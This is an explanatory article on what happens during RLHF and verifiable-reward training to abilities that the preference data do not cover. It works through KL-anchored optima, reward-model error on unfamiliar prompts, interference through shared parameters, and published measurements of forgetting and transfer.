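# What happens to skills absent from the preference data during reward optimization

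## Reward optimization and what preference data leave out

Reward optimization is a stage in the training of large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. The model writes answers, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known version, the scores come from a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. These people compare answers on only some tasks. The model already has many other abilities when this stage begins, such as translating, doing arithmetic and telling a story in many different ways, and all of them depend on the same parameters that the training adjusts.

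### From raw text to a reward model

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer, so for any prompt x the model defines a probability distribution over answers y. Researchers call this distribution the policy.

Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token across a huge body of internet text. The pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pretrained Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with fragments about gambling law and calendar systems. Tülu 3 405B, which has had the further training described below, names Bush, adds the dates of his two terms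 and stops.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a model to respond to questions with answers. It keeps the next-token objective but trains on answers that the developers want the model to imitate. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) set the pattern that most later work followed. The OpenAI team fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with example answers from about 40 contractors. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of 33,000 prompts. Each ranking can be split into pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, and these pairs, with their prompts, are the preference data.

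A reward model turns the pairs into a score for any answer. Developers usually take the SFT model and replace its last layer, which gives token probabilities, with one that gives a single number r(x, y). They assume the Bradley-Terry model of choice, under which a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal scores mean even odds, a lead of one point means 73% and a lead of two means 88%. Training minimizes, over all pairs,

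loss = −log σ( r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected) ).

This loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so adding a constant to the scores of all answers to one prompt changes nothing. The loss also doesn't determine how the network scores answers to prompts unlike any the raters saw, although the network still returns a score for them. Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward models predicted preferences with 72.4% accuracy for the labelers who produced the training data and 69.6% for a group left out of it. Both groups judged the same kind of task, so the test has little bearing on unfamiliar tasks.

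### The reward step

The policy now writes answers to a set of training prompts, and the algorithm raises or lowers the probability of each answer according to its score. This training is on-policy because the answers come from the current model rather than a fixed file. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), in which an additional network, the value function, estimates the expected score. An answer's advantage is its score minus that estimate, and tokens with a positive advantage become more likely. Once a token's probability has moved more than a small margin from what it was when the model wrote the answer, PPO stops pushing it further in that direction, which limits the damage any one batch can do.

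*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which does not use a value function. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt and calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. If all the answers score the same, every advantage is zero and the reward does not contribute to the update for that prompt. If the scores differ only slightly, the division magnifies the differences. Lambert describes this as a bias toward prompts with little variation in reward. It can be a problem when a reward model's scores on an unfamiliar task are mostly noise.

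The reward can also come from a program that checks the answer. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for a final training stage of this kind, after SFT and preference tuning. The usual rule, as given in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), gives a reward of 1 if the answer is equivalent to the known solution and 0 otherwise. This removes the raters' errors but limits the reward to tasks with checkable answers, so it still leaves some skills uncovered.

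### The objective and its optimum

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that if training maximizes only the reward, the best policy would put all its probability on the single top-scoring answer, or on the top few if they tie. This would be true even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration of the possible answers. The standard remedy is KL anchoring, which penalizes the policy for distance from the reference model, a frozen copy of an earlier version of the policy (usually the SFT model).

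The distance in question is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Take a prompt with two possible answers, A and B. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, while the tuned policy gives A 0.9 and B 0.1. The KL divergence of the policy from the reference averages the logarithm of the ratio policy/reference over the policy's own answers:

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37.

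The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree. It is not symmetric: inverting the ratio and averaging over the reference model's answers gives a different value, 0.51. A real model has too many possible answers to list, so training code estimates the divergence by sampling answers from the policy and comparing their log-probabilities under the two models, as Lambert shows in *Lecture 10* of a 2026 course on post-training.

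With a coefficient β that sets the strength of the penalty, the objective to maximize is

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(policy ‖ reference),

averaged over the training prompts. Its optimum has a closed form, and the derivation is short. Both terms are averages over answers from the policy, so they combine into one:

E[ r(x, y) − β log( policy(y|x) / reference(y|x) ) ].

Dividing by −β turns the maximization into a minimization, and writing r/β as log exp(r/β) moves the reward inside the logarithm:

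E[ log( policy(y|x) / ( reference(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) ) ) ].

The denominator is almost a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to one. Let Z(x) be its sum over all answers, and define

optimum(y|x) = reference(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The quantity to minimize is then KL(policy ‖ optimum) − log Z(x). The policy affects only the KL term, which is never negative and is zero only when the policy equals the optimum, so the optimum is the unique minimizer.

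In the example with two answers, if A has a reward of 1, B has a reward of 0, and β = 0.455, then exp(1/β) is 9. The optimal policy therefore makes A nine times as likely as B, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. It scores 0.9 − 0.455 × 0.37 ≈ 0.73 on the objective, while staying at the reference scores 0.5. Always answering A gets the full reward but scores 0.68 after the penalty.

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, the factor exp(r/β) is the evidence that an answer is a good one, and the optimum is the posterior. If the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and β = 1, the optimum is exactly the reference model's distribution conditioned on being inoffensive, with everything else about it intact. Korbak and colleagues concede that this reading explains less about how training approaches the optimum, such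 as why reward in practice grows roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence.

The same formula underlies direct preference optimization (DPO). In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) solved it for the reward, r(x, y) = β log(policy/reference) + β log Z(x), and substituted this into the Bradley-Terry loss. The Z(x) terms cancel because both answers share a prompt. This leaves a loss that trains the policy directly on stored pairs, without a reward model or fresh samples. The loss constrains only the gap between the preferred and rejected answers, and in practice both often become less likely. Lambert notes a conjecture that the lost probability goes to behaviors outside the training data, but adds that the practical effect is poorly understood.

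For skills that the reward fails to measure, the important case is a flat reward. If every answer to a prompt earns the same score, exp(r/β) is a constant, Z(x) cancels it, and the optimum is the reference model itself. Rafailov and colleagues state the general version: two rewards that differ only by an amount depending on the prompt have the same optimal policy. In Bayesian terms, evidence that fits all hypotheses equally well is no reason to update. The formula also gives the relative odds of any two answers,

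optimum(y₁|x) / optimum(y₂|x) = reference(y₁|x) / reference(y₂|x) × exp( (r₁ − r₂)/β ),

so answers with equal scores keep the odds they had before, even when other answers gain or lose.

This is not a guarantee, because the formula lets the distribution for each prompt move independently, whereas in a real network an update made for one prompt also changes the answers to others. The formula also requires β to be above zero, but Lambert lists several 2026 training recipes that drop the penalty, including those for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3. Without the penalty, a flat reward makes all policies equally good, and no term in the objective favors the old one.

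### How a skill goes uncovered

An uncovered skill is an ability or behavior that the preference data and training prompts do not test. This can happen in more than one way, and the objective has different consequences in each case.

(a) Sometimes the training prompts call for the skill but no comparison tests it. This can easily happen in RLHF, because the prompts for the reward optimization step need no human labels; Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 without any. Suppose some of the prompts are mathematics problems, but the raters compared only chat answers. The reward model then has to score two fluent solutions, one of which contains an error. If it gives correct and incorrect solutions the same score, the optimal policy keeps the original model's odds of a right answer. Exactly equal scores seem unlikely, though, because a reward model fitted to chat may well have learned to give higher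 scores to long or confident answers. If a confident tone adds half a point to the reward, then at β = 0.1 the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the confident solution by e⁵, or about 148, whether or not it is correct. Accuracy then rises or falls depending on how confidence correlates with correctness.

(b) In other cases no training prompt requires the skill. For example, a model may be able to translate after pretraining but receive no translation requests during the reward step. The objective averages over training prompts, so neither the reward nor the KL penalty is ever computed on a translation. Every way of translating, including not translating at all, is equally optimal under this objective. What happens to the skill depends on how updates made for other prompts affect it. The data of Ouyang and colleagues suggest how wide such gaps can be. Their breakdown of the preference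 prompts has ten categories of use, the largest of which is open-ended generation at 45.6%. Neither translation nor mathematics is among them, though a few such prompts may fall under "other" (3.5%), and over 96% of the dataset is in English.

(c) The property may belong to the whole distribution of answers, so that no judgment of a single answer can express it. Variety among stories is the clearest case. Expected reward is a weighted average of the scores of individual answers, so a policy that tells one story every time earns the same as a policy that spreads its probability over a thousand stories of the same quality. More comparisons would fill the gaps in mathematics or translation, but comparisons of single stories cannot fill this one. Only the KL term depends on the spread. Calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right, also has to be judged over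 many answers, because one wrong claim made with 70% confidence is almost no evidence about it.

Korbak and colleagues argue that a model's full distribution of answers matters even for a task such as summarizing a document, where it might seem that only the best answer does. The spread of answers carries information about the model's uncertainty, and methods that sample many solutions and take the most common one get better results than the single likeliest answer.

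### What can happen to it

A skill absent from the preference data may remain unchanged during reward optimization. Lambert cites Tülu 3, which kept its abilities across a broad set of other tasks when its developers ran reinforcement learning on mathematics prompts alone. The skill may also improve by transfer, when training on one task helps with another. Ouyang and colleagues found that their model could answer questions about code and sometimes follow instructions in languages other than English, although both were very rare in its training data.

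A skill missing from the preference data can also degrade. In the same project, scores fell below GPT-3's on the reading-comprehension tests SQuAD and DROP, the sentence-completion test HellaSwag and French-to-English translation. A decline in an ability the model had before training is called forgetting, and Ouyang and colleagues called the loss that comes with tuning to human preferences an "alignment tax". Because the project produced both gains and losses, a skill's absence from the preference data does not by itself determine whether it improves or degrades.

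A skill is suppressed when the model no longer uses it by default but still could. For example, a tuned model might respond to a French sentence with a friendly remark about the French language, yet translate the sentence easily when the prompt includes two worked examples. A benchmark with no examples in its prompts would give this model the same low score as a model that had lost the skill. Telling the two apart requires another test, such as changing the prompt or briefly retraining the model to see how quickly the skill returns.

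## How training on some prompts changes behaviour on others

A skill absent from the preference data can change in two ways. The reward model may give wrong scores to kinds of answers that were missing from its training comparisons, and optimization then trains the policy on those scores. Training on other prompts can also change the skill, because the same parameters produce the answers to every prompt.

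### Wrong rewards on unfamiliar prompts

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, derive a limit on how misleading a reward model's scores can be. Take the policy's average reward according to the reward model, and its average according to the raters' true preferences. The gap between the two is at most

C × √L,

where L is the reward model's mean squared error on data like its own training data. C is a coverage factor. It equals 1 when the policy's prompts and answers follow the same distribution as that data, and it grows as they depart from it.

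One part of C comes from the prompts. If each kind of prompt has a share ρ in the reward step and a share ρ_label in the preference data, this part is the square root of the sum of ρ²/ρ_label. Suppose mathematics makes up 1% of the preference data and 50% of the prompts in the reward step. This part is √(0.5²/0.01 + 0.5²/0.99) ≈ 5.0, so the error can be up to five times as large as on familiar data. If the preference data contain no mathematics, this part is infinite and the theorem sets no limit on the error. The other part of C comes from the answers. It grows as the policy moves away from the models that wrote the answers the raters saw, so the scores can become less reliable during training even if the prompts stay the same.

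This is a worst case, and a reward model may do well on a subject its raters never covered. The usual test, on held-out data from the same domain, can't settle whether it does, because it measures only whether the reward model learned that domain's preferences (*When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, 2026). In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) built a harder test from chat, writing, reasoning and safety prompts for which exactly one of several candidate answers was appropriate. The best of 24 reward models picked the right answer 49.27% of the time. The prompts vary what the user wants more than the subject, so this is only indirect evidence about unseen domains.

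Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia trained the models in *Nemotron-Cascade* in a series of reinforcement learning stages, starting with RLHF and moving on to instruction following, mathematics and code. They had trained their reward model on 82,000 preference pairs. When they used RLHF prompts unlike those in the pairs, training often became unstable or collapsed, which they attributed to inaccurate or misleading scores. In early experiments, including mathematics prompts in the RLHF stage also lowered the score on AIME 2025, a competition mathematics exam, by 2%. They removed all mathematics and competitive programming prompts from the stage and took the remaining prompts from the reward model's data. Although their final reward model scored 98.4% on the reasoning part of RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, they still preferred to score mathematics with a program that checks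 answers.

Amazon's developers had similar trouble with Rufus-Air, whose training ends with an RLHF stage (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, *Rufus-Air*, 2026). They tried prompts from several public preference datasets. The reward model scored answers to HelpSteer3's varied, complex prompts inconsistently, and reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. Training on prompts from HH-RLHF, a dataset with much shorter answers, made coding and instruction following worse. The developers then dropped about a third of the HH-RLHF examples, whose stored responses were missing, empty or otherwise degenerate, and trained on the remaining prompts. The benchmarks they monitored then moved by at most 1.3 points. AIME 2024 fell from 85.0 to 83.75, for example, and the instruction-following test IFBench rose from 80.0 to 80.7. The comparison doesn't prove that unreliable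 reward scores caused the earlier damage, because changing the prompts also changes which parameters the training moves.

Chang and colleagues also calculated how much GRPO can magnify scoring errors by dividing by the standard deviation, using an earlier stage in which a language model graded answers to search questions. In a group of 16, a single answer that beats the rest gets an advantage of 3.75 whether it leads by a full point or a tenth of a point, so a grading error of 0.1 can count as much as a real solution. Without the division, scores on held-out questions ranged from 55.8 to 64.8 during training, compared with 49.7 to 58.7 with it.

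### The effect of one update on other prompts

Removing the unfamiliar prompts removes the wrong rewards, but not the effect of shared parameters. Suppose the model writes answer y to prompt x and the answer has advantage A. A simple gradient step with learning rate η changes the parameters by η · A · ∇log π(y|x), where π is the policy and the gradient ∇ lists how much each parameter affects the log-probability. For a small step, the change in any other log-probability is that answer's own gradient multiplied by the step:

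Δ log π(y′|x′) ≈ η · A · ⟨∇log π(y′|x′), ∇log π(y|x)⟩.

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which multiplies the two gradients parameter by parameter and adds up the results. If it is positive, the probability of y′ moves in the same direction as that of y, rising when y has a positive advantage and falling when y has a negative one. If it is negative, the probability of y′ moves in the opposite direction. If it is near zero, the probability of y′ hardly changes, either because the two answers depend on different parameters or because the effects cancel. *TraPO* (2025) gives a version of the rule for GRPO, which compares the gradient of y′ with the weighted sum of the gradients for the correct answers in the group minus the weighted sum for the wrong answers.

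The inner product tends to be large when a network processes two inputs in a similar way. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) illustrate this with a small network that reads handwritten digits. A training step on a 4 also raises the probability of the label "4" for images of a 9, which look similar to a 4, and has little effect on images that look different. They also found that, among answers to the same prompt, pushing down an already unlikely answer moves most of the lost probability to the answer that was most likely before, while nearly all the others fall too. This may explain where the probability goes when DPO makes both the preferred and the rejected answer less likely.

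A one-parameter model shows how training can weaken a skill that the preference data doesn't cover. Suppose a weight w sets the probability of a short answer to σ(w) on both chat prompts and reading comprehension prompts. For reading comprehension, the right answer is a short phrase from a passage. At w = 0, the probability of a short answer is 0.50 on both. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to w is 1 − σ(w) = 0.5 for a short answer and −σ(w) = −0.5 for a long one.

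Now suppose that the raters compare only chat answers and prefer long ones. The model writes a long chat answer, which has an advantage of 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the log-probability of a short answer to a reading question changes by

0.1 × 0.5 × (0.5 × −0.5) = −0.0125,

and the probability falls from 0.500 to about 0.494. A short chat answer with an advantage of −0.5 has the same effect. After many such steps w reaches −2, and the chance of a short answer is 0.12 on both kinds of prompt, though no reward ever touched reading comprehension. The KL divergence on chat is then

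0.12 × ln(0.12/0.50) + 0.88 × ln(0.88/0.50) ≈ 0.33 nats,

a nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

A KL penalty on the chat prompts would have limited the damage to reading comprehension. If a long chat answer gets a reward of 1 and a short one 0, the best value of w under the penalty is −1/β, so β = 0.5 gives w = −2. Doubling β gives w = −1, where the chance of a short answer is 0.27 on both kinds of prompt. Because both kinds of prompt share w, the penalty protects reading comprehension exactly as much as it reduces the change that the chat raters wanted.

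Data from the neglected task can work better if the model has a parameter that affects only that task. If a second weight v acts only on reading-comprehension prompts, the chance of a short answer there is σ(w + v). Chat training leaves v at zero because v doesn't affect chat answers and so gets no gradient from the chat reward or penalty. Training on reading comprehension can then raise v to 2, which restores the 0.50 chance of a short answer on those prompts, while w stays at −2 and the chat answers stay long.

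The RLHF stage of Nemotron-Cascade had both helpful and harmful effects. It used no KL penalty and, in the final version, no mathematics or code prompts. But the 8-billion-parameter model that reasons at length before answering still rose from 71.6 to 75.1 on AIME 2025 and from 56.7 to 67.3 on LiveCodeBench v6, a programming test. Wang and colleagues think the model learned to avoid rambling and repetition, which the reward model scored low, and that this carried over to its reasoning. On IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys strict instructions, the same model fell from 66.3 to 45.5. They note that many RLHF prompts resemble those in IFEval, while the reward model rewards qualities that can conflict with strict constraints. Wrong rewards and shared parameters could both have contributed to the fall. The next stage rewarded the model for meeting such constraints, which raised its IFEval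 score to 83.3 but lowered its AIME 2025 score from 75.1 to 72.3.

In a real update, thousands of tokens affect the same parameters at once. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers*, measured this effect in on-policy distillation, where a stronger model supplies an advantage for each token that the policy writes. When they updated on one token position at a time, the token's probability moved in the direction of its own advantage almost every time, but in normal training, with many positions in each update, it did so only about half the time. In one sample of 200 positions, a single end-of-text token accounted for 32% of the influence that positions had on each other. The rest of the batch therefore largely determines how a token's probability changes, even when the token has its own reward. An answer to a prompt outside the training set contributes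 no term to the update that could counter the others.

### Interference measured between domains

Researchers usually measure interference between whole tasks by the cosine of the angle between the tasks' gradients, which is the inner product of the gradients divided by the product of their lengths. The cosine is 1 if the gradients point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

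Reinforcement learning studies differ on how closely the updates from different domains align. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) reports conflicts between chat and mathematics gradients when a model trains on both, with large differences between the network's modules. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compares the total weight changes in models trained on different domains. The changes fall on many of the same weights, where their cosine similarity is positive but modest. The similarity is higher among the three reasoning domains than between those domains and instruction following or agent tasks. In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026), Zhu, Jin and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model separately on mathematics, science, logic and code and found cosine similarities of only about 0.00001 between the weight changes. They trained small add-on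 matrices instead of the full network, so the figure may not carry over to full training.

Zhu and colleagues' scores show that training on one task can affect others even when the weight changes for different tasks are nearly perpendicular. Training on mathematics alone raised the science score from 34.9% to 42.5%, and on average an untrained task improved by 2.3%. The effect of mathematics training on science depends on how the weight change lines up with the science gradient, which the cosine between two finished weight changes does not measure.

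Harm can also occur when the gradients are nearly perpendicular. Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026), in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on code, mathematics, question answering and creative writing, one after another. The mathematics score was 66.49 after the mathematics stage, then fell to 59.90 after question answering and 57.66 after creative writing, two stages in which mathematics was uncovered. Yet in a separate run that trained on all four domains together, the cosine between the mathematics and question-answering gradients stayed close to zero. Individual modules showed consistent conflict or agreement that was not visible in the overall cosine.

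Ding and colleagues explain the damage by adding the term that the first-order rule omits. If later training moves the parameters by δ, the loss on mathematics changes by

g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ,

where g is the gradient of the mathematics loss before the move and H describes how sharply that loss curves, averaged along the path. Once training on mathematics has converged, g is close to zero, so the first term is small whatever the next task is. The second term can still be large if δ points in a direction where the loss curves steeply. It need not even involve the weights that mathematics training changed most. Among the most-changed tenth of neurons in each layer, the overlap between any two domains was below 0.19 (on a scale where 1 means identical sets). Among the neurons most active while the model answered, the overlap between mathematics and question answering was 0.515. Question-answering training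 could therefore disturb neurons that mathematics relied on but had barely altered.

They tested this by undoing part of the question-answering update, resetting neurons that were active in both tasks, had changed a lot and had moved in conflicting directions. Resetting 1.3% of the neurons recovered 20.4% of the lost mathematics accuracy, while resetting a random 1.3% recovered none. Resetting a broader selection that included attention weights, 9.8% in all, recovered 57.4% and lowered the question-answering score by only 0.13 points. This is better evidence than the gradient comparisons because the test changes the suspected cause directly, although it comes from single training runs. The curvature measurements are less consistent. At the end of mathematics training, the loss curved 4.5 times as steeply along the selected changes as along random ones in the same layers, but at two later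 checkpoints the curvature was negative.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) also found in *One Step, One Lead* that gradient cosines predict damage poorly. In 9 of their 16 controlled runs, the gradients of two domains had a positive cosine, yet some of these runs still lost a lot of performance after the next update. Across all 16, the correlation between the overall gradient measure and later damage was only −0.19. A better predictor was how far an update raised token probabilities that the previous update had lowered, which correlated with damage at 0.40 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.69).

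## Measured losses and gains in abilities outside the training data

Misleading rewards and shared parameters can improve or weaken an untrained ability, so researchers have to measure how much a model loses or gains. The best-known early measurements are of InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues built in 2022 by training GPT-3 with supervised fine-tuning and then PPO.

### InstructGPT and the alignment tax

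The versions with 175 billion parameters got these scores when the prompt contained no worked examples:

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | After SFT | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, questions about a passage (F1) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 |
| DROP, questions that need counting or arithmetic over a passage (F1) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 |
| French-to-English translation (BLEU) | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 |

F1 measures how much an answer's words overlap with those of a reference answer. BLEU compares short sequences of words in a translation with those in a reference translation.

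Scores fell on DROP, SQuADv2 and translation. SFT accounts for 11.7 of the 14.4 points lost on DROP, before reward optimization began. PPO accounts for 14.0 of the 20.6 points lost on SQuADv2 and 12.7 of the 14.7 points lost on translation. Attributing the entire drop between GPT-3 and the finished model to reward optimization would therefore overstate its effect. Accuracy improved on RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, rising from 0.56 to 0.70, where guessing gives about 0.50. These PPO scores are for the version without pretraining text in its updates; adding that text greatly reduced the losses.

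Part of the fall on the two reading tests may be a change of style, with the model giving long answers to reading questions as it does in chat. If the reference answer is "Marie Curie", the answer "It was Marie Curie who discovered it" is correct, but five of its seven words are extra, so its F1 is only 0.44. This explanation fits translation less well because the reference is already a full sentence, although adding a remark to a translation also lowers its BLEU score.

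At about the same time, researchers at Anthropic found that the alignment tax depended on model size. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) used a long prompt to steer models toward helpful and honest answers. The prompt made small models less capable but did not harm large ones. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), small models got worse on a wide range of tests after RLHF. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better than before when given no worked examples, and about as well as before when given some. Size can't be the whole explanation, because InstructGPT was larger than any of these models and still lost a third of its SQuADv2 score.

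### Counting each question separately

A model that forgets 50 answers and learns 50 others keeps the same average score, but a user who needs one of the forgotten facts is worse off. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares a model's answers to each question before and after training. It counts a right answer that becomes wrong as forgetting, and a wrong answer that becomes right as backward transfer, a term from research on models that learn tasks in sequence.

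Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 test questions correctly before training and 700 after, so its accuracy falls by 10 percentage points. If 150 answers went from right to wrong and 50 went from wrong to right, forgetting is 15% and backward transfer is 5%.

Some of these changes are only luck. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows the answer or picks one of the k options at random. If its accuracy is a, wrong guesses make up 1 − a of the test. There should be one lucky guess for every k − 1 wrong ones, so lucky guesses make up (1 − a)/(k − 1). The share of questions that go from right to wrong by luck alone is then

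(1 − a_before)/(k − 1) × (1 − a_after).

In the example this is 0.2/3 × 0.3 = 0.02, which leaves 13% forgetting. The same expression applies to changes in the other direction, so backward transfer falls to 3% and the difference between the two is still 10 points. The method also gives a ceiling on forgetting, which is the share of questions the model originally answered correctly without lucky guesses. That share is (k × a − 1)/(k − 1), or 73% here, and the model has forgotten about 18% of those answers.

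The correction covers blind guessing but not partial knowledge. The tests sample answers with some randomness, so a model with partial knowledge might get a question right 70% of the time. If this were true of every question, 21% of the answers would go from right to wrong between two runs of the same model, and the correction would remove only 3 percentage points of that. In practice the noise seems to be much smaller. Harmon and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning left Intellect-2, a model with 32 billion parameters, largely unchanged, since it made negligible gains even on the mathematics tests the training was meant to improve. It shows 1.3% forgetting and 1.4% backward transfer, which gives a rough noise level for large models. Smaller models are probably unsure more often, so their noise level may be higher.

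Harmon and colleagues compared close to 30 models with their starting checkpoints on 12 public benchmarks. The ranges below are percentages of questions, totaled across all subjects and corrected for guessing.

| Stage of training | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on code or mathematics | 6.4–12.9 | 4.2–6.3 |
| Instruction tuning | 6.7–13.0 | 7.4–11.4 |
| Reasoning training from a base model | 5.4–21.4 | 6.7–15.4 |
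| Reasoning training from an instruction-tuned model, little data | 2.6–7.7 | 5.8–9.1 |
| Reasoning training from an instruction-tuned model, much data | 1.3–28.8 | 1.4–9.7 |

The averages hide many gains and losses on individual answers. Instruction tuning of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 changed 6.7% of the answers from right to wrong and 8.2% from wrong to right, so the average rose by only 1.5 points although about 15% of the answers switched between right and wrong.

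Most of the losses are smaller than might be expected from earlier research. Many earlier experiments trained a model on one narrow task after another and reported heavy forgetting, whereas Harmon and colleagues studied models that developers had released. The breadth of the training data probably matters. OpenThinker3, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a mix of domains, forgot 8.4% and gained 9.7%. A Nemotron model of the same size, trained on reasoning about code, forgot 17.7% and gained 6.7%. The two models also differ in other ways, and Harmon and colleagues found no single factor that explains the results for training on large datasets.

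The table can't isolate the effect of reward optimization, because Harmon and colleagues group SFT and reinforcement learning together. Results vary widely among the models trained with reinforcement learning. QwQ-32B forgot 5.4% and gained 10.3%, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct forgot 21.4% and gained 6.7%.

#### Which subjects suffer

QwQ-32B lost 1.5% and gained 22.5% in mathematics, lost 2.2% and gained 13.8% in science and technology, and lost 15.7% and gained 2.9% in culture. Culture was also the weakest subject for Llama 3.1 8B after instruction tuning, with 25.3% forgetting out of a possible 79.1%.

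The loss in the culture group seems to come from something about its tasks, perhaps the kind of judgment they require, rather than from a general loss of cultural knowledge during reasoning training. The group contains only two tasks, both from the BBH benchmark. One is judging whether a sentence about sports is plausible, and the other is recommending films. The liberal arts group, which covers subjects including history, law, philosophy and world religions, lost only 3.1% in QwQ-32B.

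#### Model size

Larger models forgot less in most comparisons. After instruction tuning, forgetting was 8.5% in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and 6.7% in the 32-billion-parameter version. The larger model knew more answers before tuning and forgot about 9% of them, compared with 17% for the smaller one. The s1.1 models, which trained on a small set of worked reasoning examples, showed a similar pattern, forgetting 7.7% at 7 billion parameters and 3.9% at 32 billion.

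This agrees with the early Anthropic results, but there are exceptions. After further pretraining on code, Qwen2.5 lost 6.8% at 3 billion parameters, 8.0% at 14 billion and 6.4% at 32 billion, with no consistent trend. In the culture and general knowledge groups, forgetting was greater in the larger instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models than in the smallest one. Harmon and colleagues also cite work by Luo and colleagues in which forgetting grew with size between 1 and 7 billion parameters. Backward transfer also tends to shrink in larger models, from 10.5% to 8.2% in the same Qwen2.5 comparison, presumably because a strong model has fewer wrong answers to correct.

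### Training on mathematics and testing elsewhere

Studies of RLVR can separate the effect of the reward more cleanly, since they test the same model just before and just after the reward step. Kim and No (2026), in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, trained two Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems and then gave them three tests from outside mathematics: the instruction-following test IFEval, the varied reasoning tasks of BBH, and MMLU-Pro, which has multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. The paper is mainly about a new way of sampling answers, but it also gives scores for ordinary GRPO:

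| Model | IFEval | BBH | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, before | 59.89 | 46.61 | 32.71 |
| After training on GSM8K | 60.81 | 46.59 | 32.92 |
| After training on BigMath-Easy | 59.15 | 46.55 | 33.21 |
| 14 billion parameters, before | 78.56 | 63.88 | 49.08 |
| After training on BigMath | 78.37 | 63.70 | 48.99 |

The largest change was 0.92 points on IFEval, or five of the test's 541 prompts. Mathematics, the skill being trained, improved. The smaller model's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, rose from 80.1 to 84.5, and the larger model's average on four harder mathematics tests rose from 35.5 to 40.9.

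By contrast, the RLHF stage of Nemotron-Cascade lowered its IFEval score by about 21 points. Unlike that stage's reward model, a reward for correct mathematics favors one style of answer over another only where style affects correctness. This could explain the difference, but the runs also differ in size. Kim and No's runs raised the mathematics scores by about five points, and the GSM8K run trained only small add-on matrices. A longer run that changed the model more might do more damage. The scores are also plain averages, so a stable average could hide forgetting and backward transfer that cancel out.

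Some experiments have found substantial gains in domains outside the training data. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained separate versions of Qwen3.5-4B on mathematics, code, general reasoning and text-to-SQL (turning a question into a database query), then tested each version on the other three domains. Accuracy was higher than the original model's in nine of the 12 combinations of training and test domain. The largest gain was 25.9 points, on general reasoning after training on mathematics, and the largest loss was 4.0 points, on mathematics after training on text-to-SQL.

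These figures are lower limits on accuracy rather than accuracies. Zhu, Alur and Kang wanted guarantees that hold for new problems from the same source, so they subtracted a margin for sampling error from each measured score. With r between 0 and 1, m problems and n answers per problem, the margin is

(1 + √(1/n)) × √( ln(2/δ) / (2m) ),

where δ is the permitted chance of being wrong. With 4,096 problems, 64 answers to each and δ = 0.05, it comes to about 2.4 points. The measured loss on mathematics after text-to-SQL training was therefore probably nearer 1.6 points than 4.0, and a combination listed as a loss of 0.3 would have been a small gain.

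The experiment may not be typical of RLVR, for two reasons. First, it tested compressed copies. Zhu, Alur and Kang trained a model with RLVR, then taught its behavior to a copy of the original model in which only 3,984 numbers could change, each rounded to one of five values. An update this small leaves little room for damage to other skills. Second, the gain of 25.9 points in general reasoning may not reflect better reasoning. The mathematics and general reasoning tests both required a boxed final answer within 4,096 tokens. A model that had learned from mathematics problems to finish in time and box its answer would score higher on general reasoning even if it reasoned no better than before. That would still help users, but it would not show that reasoning skills had transferred.

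### Turnover among the training problems

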